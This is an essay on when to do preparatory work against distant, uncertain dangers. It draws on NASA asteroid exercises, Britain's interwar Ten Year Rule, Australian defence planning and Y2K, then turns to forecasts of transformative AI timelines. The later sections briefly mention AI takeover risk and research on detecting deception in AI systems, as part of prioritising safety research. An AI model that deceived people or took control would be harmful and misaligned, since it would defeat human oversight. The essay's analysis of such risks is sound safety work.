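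Waiting seven months, from April to November 2024, would probably delay the first close look at the asteroid by a year, even though the impact is 14 years away. NASA gives three years as the usual time to build a flyby mission. In April, the September 2027 launch was 41 months away, which left five months of slack. By November it would be 34 months away, two months less than the usual build time. The earlier launch would be only a year away by then, and several participants considered it unfeasible to cut two years from a mission's schedule.

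Waiting would also resolve only some of the uncertainty. Experts said new telescope observations would improve the estimate of the orbit within a day or two, but the chance of impact might still be neither zero nor 100%. The object's size would remain highly uncertain without a spacecraft. If the observations ruled out an impact, NASA could cancel the flyby and lose only what it had spent in seven months, much less than the full price.

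Senior leaders favoured the two missions over waiting, but didn't expect to be able to start them, because they thought Congress probably wouldn't pay for reconnaissance until an impact was certain. One participant wrote that "Congress will tell us to wait". Congress might behave differently with a real asteroid, but the officials know how their budgets work. In the meantime, the leaders would begin design studies and look for spacecraft already in space that could change course, such as NASA's Lucy probe. Engineers warned that a spacecraft built for another purpose might not be able to collect the necessary measurements.

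A long warning also brought problems that the six-month exercise didn't have. The work would have to continue through annual budgets, at least three presidential terms, and the retirement of many of the participants. It would also have to withstand warning fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a danger they have heard about for years. FEMA officials, who usually deal with disasters days or weeks away, thought 14 years was a very long time. Space agency officials thought it left little room for error, and others came to agree as they saw the mission timetables.

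NASA found no agreement on how to choose between missions or how much risk to accept. Ramming an asteroid was the only deflection method that had been tested in space, and it had been tested only once. No international body existed to prepare countries on the ground, although two international bodies already coordinated asteroid warnings and space missions. Two years after the first exercise, NASA again listed the inability to launch a reconnaissance mission quickly as a gap.

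Ground preparations could mostly wait, because it made little sense to plan an evacuation of Madrid or Memphis while the danger zone crossed several continents. But participants thought that stronger buildings and better shelters would be worth having anyway, and that a small team could start working out what emergency managers would need to know.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably between 40 and 90 metres across that might hit Earth in December 2032. By mid-February 2025, NASA put the chance of impact at about 3%, unusually high for an asteroid of that size. About a week later, further observations had lowered the estimate to nearly zero, so no one needed to launch a mission to the asteroid.

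The estimated chance of impact could rise before it fell even if the earlier calculations were right. Suppose an asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide. If Earth lies on that line, the chance of impact is 1%. If better measurements shorten the line to a third of its length and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When further measurements shorten the line again, Earth will probably fall outside it, and the chance will drop to zero.

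This supports waiting, as Apophis did. But waiting worked because telescopes could still see the asteroid, which was moving away and would soon have been too faint to observe until 2028. If an impact had still been possible then, and work had only begun on a reconnaissance spacecraft that took three years to build, it would have launched only about a year before the possible impact. The first step was therefore to observe the asteroid as much as possible, which was cheap and would have been impossible a few months later.

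### Building capacity early

In a 2014 essay, Ord gives a more general rule for the order of work. He says that people see distant threats less clearly, which favours waiting, but that three kinds of work help most when people do them early.

Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. A movement might be training many specialists for one risk when it needs people who could work on several. If someone notices early, less of that training is wasted.

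Self-improvement means gaining lasting abilities that take little effort to maintain. Someone who takes a degree at 20 benefits from it for longer than someone who takes it at 50. An organisation can also improve itself by becoming more efficient, gaining influence or making its own collapse less likely.

Growth means working now to have more workers or money later. Someone who invests their earnings at a few percent a year above inflation can pay for twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting may increase the amount of work much more, because recruits can find more recruits. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours later. He adds that growing too fast may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and that growth levels off once the people easiest to persuade have joined.

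On this view, direct work on a particular danger is better left until later, when people know more about what will help. General resources such as money and political influence are safer to build up early, because their owners can use them on whatever turns out to matter. Ord guesses that work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much now, but he gives no calculation for this or for his low estimate of early research.

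A simple model can show how the balance depends on the warning. Suppose that a team can either recruit, which makes it grow at a continuous rate g, or do direct work. If it has T years, recruits for the first s of them and does direct work for the rest, the total amount of direct work, measured in years of work by the original team, is

work = e^(g × s) × (T − s)

This is largest when s = T − 1/g. If the team can grow at 20% a year, 1/g is five years, so it should switch to direct work five years before the danger arrives, however long the warning was.

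| Warning | Years of recruiting first | Direct work done | Direct work without recruiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| 20 years | 15 | 100 | 20 |

With five years' warning or less, the team should start direct work immediately. With 20 years, it can do five times as much by recruiting first. A longer warning changes the first job from direct work to building capacity, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

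The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. At 5% a year, 1/g is 20 years, so even a team with 20 years' warning should begin direct work at once. The model also leaves out several reasons to start direct work earlier. Growth may level off, and serial work may take longer than the five years at the end. If the danger comes after 15 years instead of 20, a team that followed the plan will have done no direct work.

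### Does reconnaissance fit the rule?

In the 2024 exercise, the leaders preferred to start by building a spacecraft for one particular asteroid. That looks like direct work, and it had to start 14 years ahead, so it would be an exception to any rule that direct work should come late.

Ord's exception for early research that clarifies a danger covers a flyby, because he values such research as course setting. A flyby would guide later missions by helping determine whether a few ramming spacecraft were enough. Ord also justifies his other exceptions by what the research does for later work.

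If people can call any early work "course setting" once it turns out to be useful, the rule is true by definition and they can't use it to decide what to do first. It is still of some use if they apply it before the work begins, by asking what later decision the results could change and by what date the results would have to arrive. The flyby passes that test, but building 12 ramming spacecraft immediately doesn't, because engineers wouldn't yet know whether they needed one, 12 or a different method.

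Asteroid deflection is harder to fit into Ord's account, in which direct work generally becomes more valuable as the danger approaches, unless it needs a long sequence of steps. A push on an asteroid becomes less valuable with every year that passes, even if engineers have already done all the preparation. Waiting brings more knowledge, but it also increases the push needed.

In the 2024 case, learning more about the asteroid mattered more than pushing it early. Pushing it ten years before impact instead of 14 would raise the required push by 40%, but not knowing whether it was 100 or 320 metres across left its mass uncertain by a factor of 33. Spending a few years on reconnaissance would therefore be worthwhile, provided that the spacecraft left early enough. After that, there would be little more to learn and the required push would keep growing, so the deflection mission should follow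 as soon as possible. It would be a mistake to leave it until the final years because it was direct work.

Ground preparation fits Ord's rule better. Training, building standards and agreements between agencies are useful wherever the asteroid hits, and they also help with earthquakes and hurricanes. A detailed evacuation plan depends on knowing where the asteroid will hit, and leaving it unwritten in 2024 doesn't make it harder to carry out in 2037.

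What people should do first also depends on what they built before the warning came. Participants in the 2024 exercise discussed keeping spacecraft in storage, ready for a quick reconnaissance mission. With 14 years' notice, a stored spacecraft would provide measurements a year or more sooner. With six months' notice, nobody could build one after the discovery, so a stored spacecraft might be the only way to get the measurements at all. The equipment that is most useful on a short warning therefore has to be built before the asteroid is discovered.

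## What have governments and firms done with long warnings?

The officials in NASA's 2024 exercise feared that budgets, elections and fatigue would use up much of a 14-year warning before anyone built anything. Governments and firms have had warnings of about that length, or thought they had. Between the world wars, Britain planned on the assumption that the next great war was at least ten years away. Australia later assumed it would get ten years' notice of a major attack. Governments and firms also knew the exact date of the Year 2000 computer problem. Three cases are too few to show how often people waste long warnings, and even in the British case, historians still disagree about how much harm the waiting did.

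### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, nine months after the First World War ended, the British Cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The aim of this Ten Year Rule was to help the chancellor cut spending and balance his budget, according to Peden's *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* (2009).

That month the prime minister, David Lloyd George, cited a precedent in Parliament to defend cuts (Hansard, 1919). After the Napoleonic Wars, the Duke of Wellington had advised the government that Europe had had enough fighting for a generation and that the real dangers were financial, social and industrial. Britain then stayed out of big European wars for about forty years. The 1919 forecast was also correct, and the next big war began ten years after the period it covered.

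The original assumption had an end date, which in February 1924 was still five and a half years away if taken literally. When an MP asked about the assumption that month, the prime minister replied that his government had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction" (Hansard 1924).

In July 1928, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet, recommended a version of the rule without an end date, under which planners would assume "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* lists safeguards: the committee would review the assumption every year by June, and any department that thought circumstances had changed had a duty to ask for an earlier review. The rule stayed in force through the reviews due in 1929, 1930 and 1931, and the Cabinet dropped it in March 1932.

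### Why the start date never came closer

Suppose that rearmament takes seven years. If planners in 1928 expect no war before 1938, they have to start by 1931. They have three years of slack in 1928, one in 1930 and none in 1931. Under the rolling rule, however, a planner in 1931 expected no war before 1941 and could wait until 1934. In any year t,

latest start date = t + 10 − 7 = t + 3

The work is always due to start in three years' time, so nobody ever has to start it.

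A rolling assumption can still be reasonable if war looks equally remote every year, because there is no fixed date to prepare for. But planners then have to notice when the assumption stops being true. If preparation takes seven years, they can notice up to three years late and still finish in time.

Britain went to war in September 1939, so the Ten Year Rule's assumption that no major war would come within ten years became false in September 1929. That was more than three years before Hitler took power, and nobody could have known the date. The Cabinet dropped the rule two and a half years later, seven and a half years before the war. If rearmament really took seven years, Britain still had time, but it had to start almost at once.

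| Part of the last ten years before the war | Length | State of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| September 1929 to March 1932 | 2½ years | The rule still applied |
| March 1932 to February 1936 | almost 4 years | The rule had gone, but Britain had no full rearmament programme |
| February 1936 to September 1939 | just over 3½ years | Rearmament, with tight spending limits until autumn 1938 |

Britain therefore lost more of those ten years after the rule ended than while it was in force. But the table understates the rule's possible effect, because the forces and the arms industry had been running down since the early 1920s, which left more to rebuild later. If each year of neglect adds three months to the preparation time, slack shrinks by 15 months a year instead of 12.

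The forum user NOMISYRRUC quotes the official history of British strategy on how far the army had run down. In 1914 it could mobilise six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in three weeks, but by 1931 only two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades in the first three months of a war. According to the history, this mattered less if war really was ten years off, but it was doubtful that any government would get so much warning or use the time.

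The rule also gave no reason to delay work that takes longer than ten years. At the building rate Britain accepted in a 1930 naval treaty, re-equipping its fleet with modern ships would have taken about fifteen years, and Britain was building more slowly than that. Planners who took the rule literally should have been building faster.

### Was it the rule or the money?

The economic historian M. M. Postan wrote the official history of British war production. In its first chapter, *Introductory*, he says that the government let the forces run down while acting on the ten-year assumption. Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, spreads the blame more widely. He gives three reasons why plans from the 1920s were still incomplete in 1933: the rule, the hopeful foreign policy that made it acceptable, and a shortage of money that the Great Depression made worse. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year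 Rule*, argues that the rule had very little effect. (Churchill was the chancellor who pressed for the rolling version in 1928.)

Total defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, but nearly 90% of that fall had happened by 1921–22, as Britain disbanded its wartime forces. The fall is therefore weaker evidence against the rule than it looks. Postan's figures for weapons and warlike stores are a better test, because they cover the years before and after the 1928 change. The totals below add up his figures for the three services, which he says gives an error of less than 5%.

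| Year ending March | Spending on arms | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | £19 million | |
| 1928 | £26 million | Last year before the rolling rule |
| 1930 | £25 million | Second budget year under the rolling rule |
| 1931 | £21 million | London Naval Treaty; Depression |
| 1932 | £21 million | Last year of the rule |
| 1933 | £20 million | First year without the rule |

Spending rose for four years under the original assumption, then levelled off and fell slightly after 1928. The only sharp drop came in the year to March 1931, when spending fell by £3.7 million for the navy, which had just accepted new treaty limits, and by £0.7 million for the army. Air force spending rose by £1 million that year. When the Cabinet dropped the rule, it told the forces not to take this as permission to spend regardless of the country's finances, and arms spending didn't rise the following year.

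These figures support the historians who blame a shortage of money, at least for the early 1930s. They are weaker evidence about the 1920s, because nobody knows how much the armed forces would have received without the rule. The rule and the shortage were also not entirely separate causes, since a chancellor can refuse a request for money more easily when the government assumes peace.

Historians also dispute how far the arms industry had declined. Postan reports that the Woolwich arsenal employed 65,000 people in 1918 and fewer than 7,000 by 1933, and that only one of four great armament firms survived. Edgerton (2008), in *The British military-industrial complex in history*, argues that the industry remained substantial, with at least 84,000 workers before rearmament, and notes that Britain was probably the world's largest exporter of aircraft until the mid-1930s. Comparisons with 1918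 exaggerate the decline, since no country keeps its wartime factories running in peacetime. But even an industry that is large by foreign standards can be too small to expand quickly.

### Four years without a rule

In 1933 the heads of the armed forces reported serious deficiencies in all their departments, and a committee began work in November on a programme to correct the worst of them. The following February, the air secretary told the Cabinet that he was gravely worried about how fast other countries were building up their air forces. He nevertheless proposed only to add two new squadrons for home defence and rebuild two that existed on paper.

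The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935) records his reasons. Disarmament talks were still going on, and practical tasks such as training people, buying land for airfields and putting up buildings would take some years. The slowness of this work was a reason to start at once, because airfields and trained crews would be useful whichever aircraft the air force eventually bought. He instead treated it as a reason not to plan anything bigger for the coming year.

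In autumn 1934 the Cabinet decided to make up the deficiencies within five years, according to the next chapter of Postan's history, *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*. That deadline fell in autumn 1939, when war broke out, so the plan left no room for delay. Much of it was also out of date. Gibbs explains that although Germany was already rearming, the government was trying to complete programmes from the 1920s, such as a 52-squadron air force first approved in 1923. Ministers did not ask for new programmes based on current needs until July 1935.

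The early air plans also provided too few reserves. They were meant to impress Germany and reassure the British public, so they put as many aircraft as possible in the front line. The programme that the Cabinet approved in February 1936 provided for more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years and far larger reserves. By then the air force had been expanding for two years, but some of that effort had gone into the wrong things.

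Peden warns against judging the build-up by what happened in 1939. For most of the 1930s, the government aimed to deter aggression indefinitely rather than to be ready for war on a particular date, though the service chiefs were planning from 1934 to be ready by 1939. A steady, affordable build-up makes more sense as a deterrent than as preparation for a war five years away.

### Which parts of rearmament could wait?

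The case for waiting was strongest for aircraft purchases. In 1935 the main new British fighter, the Gauntlet, could fly at 230 miles an hour. Engineers were about to produce much faster all-metal monoplanes, including the Hurricane and the Spitfire, and the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that would soon be obsolete. If Britain had bought thousands of fighters in 1932, it would have had to replace them before the war.

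The same argument doesn't apply to the people and factories that would make the new aircraft. The Air Ministry seems to have understood this. It shared its few orders among about sixteen firms to keep their designers and workshops going, although one firm, Westland, still had to make steel beer barrels for a time. Postan thinks the firms were too poor to keep up with American methods of mass production. Even so, this was a sensible way to use a long warning, because it preserved the ability to build aircraft while the ministry waited to learn which ones to build.

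The army did much less of this for tanks. The War Office had hardly any organisation for designing them and depended on a few designers at one private firm, Vickers-Armstrong. By 1936 the army had 375 tanks, and officials classed 304 of them as obsolete. In 1937 it was still using wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks on exercises.

The army's anti-tank gun is an even clearer case of failing to start. A modern design was available in the early 1930s and nobody was waiting for a better one, but the army ordered no guns until December 1935 and received none until April 1937. An order in 1932 with the same 16-month delay would have produced guns before the end of 1933, though the army had only about £2 million a year to buy and maintain all its weapons and stores.

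Chancellors had a better argument for delay than thrift. They regarded money as a fourth arm of defence, alongside the army, navy and air force. They thought Britain could not win a short war against Germany but might win a long one if it did not exhaust its finances first. On this view, saving money was itself preparation, of the kind that Ord recommends doing early.

That works only if money can buy what is needed when the time comes. Annual spending on equipment and stores rose from £37 million in the year to March 1934 to £273 million in the year to March 1939 (a different series from the table above). Nearly two-thirds of the six-year total came in the last two years. By early 1938, aircraft orders had reached the limit of what the factories could make, and money was no longer the main obstacle. Two-thirds of the way through the three-year programme, the air force had received only 4,500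 of the 8,000 aircraft, and it had ordered some 3,000 of those under earlier plans.

Britain's defence budget rose from 2.8% of national income in 1934–35 to 7.7% in 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*. Britain plainly could find the money once ministers were frightened enough, but skilled workers were harder to find. The shipbuilding workforce had fallen by about half since the early 1920s, and not all the shipbuilders who had moved away and taken other jobs would come back when the Treasury relaxed its spending limits.

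### Australia's ten years' notice

Britain's 2010 defence review used a milder version of the rule. According to The Political Quarterly, the review reorganised the forces for conflicts after 2020 and assumed that the country would enter no new ones before then. That assumption at least had a fixed end date, so the time left to prepare shrank each year.

The Ten Year Rule assumed peace, but Australia's planners assumed only that they would have warning of a major attack. For decades they held that a hostile power would need at least ten years to build the forces for one, and that Australia would see it happening. The country could therefore keep a fairly small force with the skills to expand, and put off much of what a large war would require. Preparation was supposed to speed up when signs of a buildup appeared.

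The Australian government dropped the assumption of ten years' warning in its 2020 Defence Strategic Update. It argued that military forces in the region were growing, that other countries could deploy them quickly, and that some were already using coercion short of war. The 2023 Defence Strategic Review and the 2024 National Defence Strategy repeated that Australia could no longer count on ten years.

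The warning had shortened because it no longer began when an attacker started building its forces. A country that already has the ships and missiles only has to decide to use them, and it can decide suddenly or in secret.

Preparation had also come to take longer, at least for some equipment. In 2021 Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and it expects to receive the first one built at home in the early 2040s. That is about 20 years of work, so even ten years' notice would have left a slack of about minus ten years. For submarines like these, the assumption was no longer a reason to wait, even if it was still true. The shorter warning mattered for ammunition, training and other things that take a few years, which could have waited if Australia still had ten years' notice.

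### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had pointed this out by the 1970s, but most large organisations began serious repairs only in the mid-1990s. Estimates of the worldwide repair cost ran to several hundred billion dollars. Few serious failures occurred when 2000 began.

Some of the delay was sensible. A company in 1975 could expect to replace much of its software before 2000, so repairing all of it would have been wasteful. The company had less excuse for still writing new programs with the same fault in the late 1980s, when each one added to the repair work. The deadline came earlier for some users. A bank that made a 25-year loan in 1975 immediately needed a program that could handle the year 2000.

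The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the expensive Y2K work had been unnecessary. Countries and organisations that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. If he is right, many countries and organisations could have fixed systems as they failed. His critics reply that the late starters often depended less on computers and benefited from repairs others had already made. For example, a small firm might do nothing until 1999 and then install a corrected version of its accounting software, because the supplier had started years earlier.

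If late starters fared as well as early ones, the danger may have been small, or the early starters may have removed most of it for everyone. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right unless they had similar systems and similar access to other people's repairs. The second explanation would justify a late start for a small firm that could use its supplier's repairs, but not for the supplier.

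The right time to start also depended on how much harm a failure would do. If a shop's till printed the wrong date, someone could correct it the next day, so waiting for it to fail was probably cheaper than inspecting every till in advance. A bank could not safely wait for its payment system to fail, because thousands of businesses might be unable to pay their staff while its programmers looked for the fault. Programmers everywhere else would be looking for faults at the same time.

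## How should work be timed when nobody knows the date?

People preparing for transformative AI may not know to within decades when it will arrive, whereas firms that repaired their software for the Year 2000 knew their deadline to the second. Picking an average date and planning as if it were the real one ignores this uncertainty.

In March 2026, Ord put his median date for transformative AI at 2038, about 12 years away, which means he thought it as likely to arrive before then as after. He also thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it will arrive within five years. A straight line between these two points gives a chance of about 41% that it arrives within ten. If a defence takes ten years to prepare, a team that starts today therefore has about a 41% chance of being late. A team that first waits two years, because the median date seems to leave that much slack, has a 50% chance. Each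 year of waiting, including those two, adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of being late.

The mean is even more misleading. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 years to 100, with 10% of his probability on earlier dates and 10% on later ones. Those later dates add at least ten years to the mean (10% of 100), but they don't make the next five years any safer.

### What do forecasters expect?

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. Ord forecasts AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Kokotajlo forecasts AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of early 2026, his median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.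 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

Surveys show even more disagreement. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Ord, the combined forecasts had 80% ranges that ran from years to centuries, and the expected wait shrank by about 30% between the two surveys.

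Ord thinks individuals should have broad ranges of dates because well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must believe that most of the experts outside it are wrong. One reader of Ord's essay on LessWrong replied that Ord should have narrowed his own range. That would be right if some experts had clearly better evidence than others, but an outsider can't easily tell which ones do.

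Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms, with a 28% chance that the AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. According to this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Someone who accepts a broad range of possible dates still has to decide which part of it to work on. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at it arriving in 20 to 70 years. He left out arrival after more than 70 years because work done now would probably matter less in that case.

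Someone preparing for early AI might study how to give a machine human values, and might have to guess what kind of machine it will be. Someone preparing for late AI might instead encourage students to take up AI safety, which could take decades to produce results.

In 2015 almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive late than early. Cotton-Barratt argued that this alone did not determine which case an extra researcher should prepare for. If AI comes late, many other people will have had time to work on the problem, in a richer world, but only people working now can help if it comes early.

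In his first model, the value of an extra unit of work is the probability of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. With S for soon and L for later, the comparison is

v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × m(S) / m(L)

where v is the value of the extra work, p the probability that AI arrives in that period, and m the chance that the extra work makes the difference.

To estimate m, he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, because people have very little idea how hard these problems are. For example, suppose making AI safe takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on). A field that does 100 researcher-years of work then has a 25% chance of success, one that does 1,000 has a 50% chance, and one that does 10,000 has a 75%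 chance. An extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points after the first 100, but by only about 0.01 after the first 1,000.

The value of an extra unit of work is therefore inversely proportional to the total work that people will have done by the deadline. This is true even if the extra work is done early. If other people will do 1,000 years of work by the deadline anyway, a researcher who starts today and does one year of work still adds one year to 1,000. The model would be wrong for a problem whose difficulty engineers already know fairly well, such as building an asteroid interceptor.

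The comparison then becomes

v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × n(S) / n(L) × r(L) / r(S)

Here n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness, and r is the total effort each problem will receive before people need the solution. The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of effort is worth less when the total is larger.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last row of the table belongs to his second model.

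| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Effort so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work is about three times as valuable if it prepares for early AI rather than late AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely. Most of the advantage comes from the expectation that ten times as much effort will go into preparing for late AI.

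The first model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do. The second, at the opposite extreme, assumes that work attracts more work, so each field grows exponentially until the deadline. If someone raises the total work ever done in a field by 1%, the total then stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is 100 or 100,000, so the date of the deadline doesn't matter.

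What matters instead is how large a percentage one unit of work adds today. If people have done 100 researcher-years of work on the early problem and 300 on the late one, an extra year adds 1% to the first total and a third of 1% to the second. The model is

v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × h(L) / h(S)

where h is the work done so far. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late AI is about one and a half times as valuable.

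Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in different directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. The second model probably overstates the value of preparing for AI that arrives late, because fields don't grow exponentially for 70 years. It also treats work on early and late arrival as separate fields, although someone who starts by working on early arrival may later train people who work on late arrival.

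The numbers are weak evidence. They came from a handful of colleagues in 2015, and only the probability estimates followed a discussion. Changing one number can reverse the result. If the total effort differs by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10, the first model gives 0.46 and favours late AI. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was likely to be several orders of magnitude better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat an ordinary opportunity in the other. He also suggested, with less confidence, that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

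Two of the ratios have probably changed a great deal since then. His "soon" period ends in 2035. Rough interpolation between the points of Ord's forecast gives a probability of about 37% before then and perhaps 40% to 45% in the following 50 years, so the two periods are now about equally likely on Ord's view. The field has also grown. Only as an illustration, the next table supposes that past and future work on preparing for early AI is four times as large, while work on late AI stays the same.

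| Assumptions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Medians from 2015 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Early and late arrival equally likely | 15 | 3 |
| Four times as much work on early AI | 0.8 | 0.17 |
| Both changes | 3.8 | 0.75 |

A ratio above 1 favours work on early AI. A higher chance of early arrival raises both models' ratios, and a larger field lowers them. With both changes, the two ratios differ almost exactly as they did in 2015. If work on both problems grows fourfold instead, the ratios don't change, but an extra researcher is worth only a quarter as much in either field.

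Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would naturally get the balance right. They prefer to work on close, concrete dangers, which might lead too many of them to prepare for AI arriving soon. But they also fear looking silly. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, someone who spends 20 years preparing for that will probably seem in hindsight to have wasted their career, even if the choice was sensible. He guessed that the fear of looking silly was the stronger influence. It may be weaker in 2026, since respected people now expect AI within a few years.

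### Hedging against early AI without neglecting slow work

Ord wants governments, universities and charities to do more about early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because the world would be least prepared then. He warns ministers in particular against picking whichever date is convenient when experts disagree. A mayor told that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because the experts also think it may not erupt.

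His advice to people who already work on AI safety is almost the opposite. He thinks they already hedge strongly against early AI and may even have started to bet on it. He admits this is hard to know, because nobody has a full list of what they are working on. As a result, they may neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department.

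One of his examples is a book, which takes about five years from planning to influencing anyone. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the risk of arriving too late leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that has its effect immediately. On the interpolation used above, a ten-year project keeps about 59% of its value, so it would have to do about 1.7 times as much good.

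Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it remains their best option about half the time after this correction. He points to Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 and which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. But he chose this example knowing it had succeeded, and a fair comparison would include the many new organisations that never grow.

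The world will also change during a long wait, which affects what work will be useful. If AI arrives in 2035, there will have been at least two more US presidential elections. Different companies may lead the field, using methods nobody has invented yet. China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Ord concludes that people should put less effort into plans that depend on today's politicians and companies, and should avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years. Cotton-Barratt had the same worry about people who sound too sure that AI is coming soon.

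Different people can prepare for different dates. In the earlier recruiting example, a team with 20 years' warning grew at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which means about 22% more people each year. If everyone recruits for the first 15 years, the team does as much direct work in the last five as the original team would do in about 100. But if the danger comes in year 5, it has done none. If a tenth of the original members do direct work from the start instead, the total after 20 years falls from about 100 years' work to 92, but the team has done half a year's work by year 5. With logarithmic returns, the 8% loss matters little, and the first half-year of work may be very valuable if almost nobody else has started.

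### Should early arrival count for even more?

In a reply to Ord, Greenblatt agrees that people should take a broad range of dates seriously but thinks most people should still prepare for AI arriving early. He expects early arrival to be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove, and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. People may also think better about concrete problems than remote ones. He adds that work aimed at early AI usually stays useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late AI does if it comes early.

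Another reader doubted that preparing for early AI does so little harm if AI comes late. AI companies can argue that they should build the technology first, as safely as possible, because it is coming soon anyway, and their work then makes it come sooner. This is a good objection to some projects, but it hardly applies to research on detecting deception in existing systems.

If early AI is more dangerous or easier to influence, Ord's 80% overvalues slow projects. The forum post *Timelines to what?* suggests giving work a weight of 3 if it is aimed at AI arriving before 2029, 1 if it is aimed at 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 if it is aimed at later dates. Applied to Ord's forecast, these weights raise the share of attention for AI before 2029 from about 10% to 36% and cut the share for AI after 2036 from about 55% to 22%. The post warns that the weights may be completely wrong, since they come from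 a survey that asked a slightly different question.

The book would also lose more value if success in the next five years counted three times as much as success later. A book that missed those years would keep 57% of its value instead of 80%, which is still enough to justify a project twice as good as the alternative.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would go well afterwards, a consideration that Cotton-Barratt's models leave out. The paper compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, two researchers estimated the chance that a world without an AI takeover would also avoid other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing power, and end up with good values.

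The future would be 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by one researcher's estimates, and 54% more valuable by the other's. Someone who can reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage this. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, so they should focus on dates nearer 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively favours dates nearer 2045, when society is more likely to have avoided a takeover. It calls the note rough, and says that repeating the exercise on a different day could easily change which scenario had the most valuable future. The division between researchers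 and funders seems more reliable than the numbers, because it depends mainly on how quickly each can act.

Slow research may also retain some value if AI arrives before the work is finished, for example four years into a ten-year programme. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI systems could take up unfinished research, and that a partly developed idea would help people direct them. This works only if people can trust the AI enough to let it do safety research, and if it has time to finish before more dangerous systems appear.

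### Will the date become clear in time?

Waiting for better information worked with the asteroid Apophis because astronomers ruled out an impact while there were still years left to deflect it with little effort. But Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until shortly before the events, when only crude and hasty responses will be possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) gives the best-known argument for this. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student looked calm while checking the others' reactions, and saw that the others looked calm too.

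A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky argues that no event will do the same for advanced AI, because people will always be able to dispute the signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

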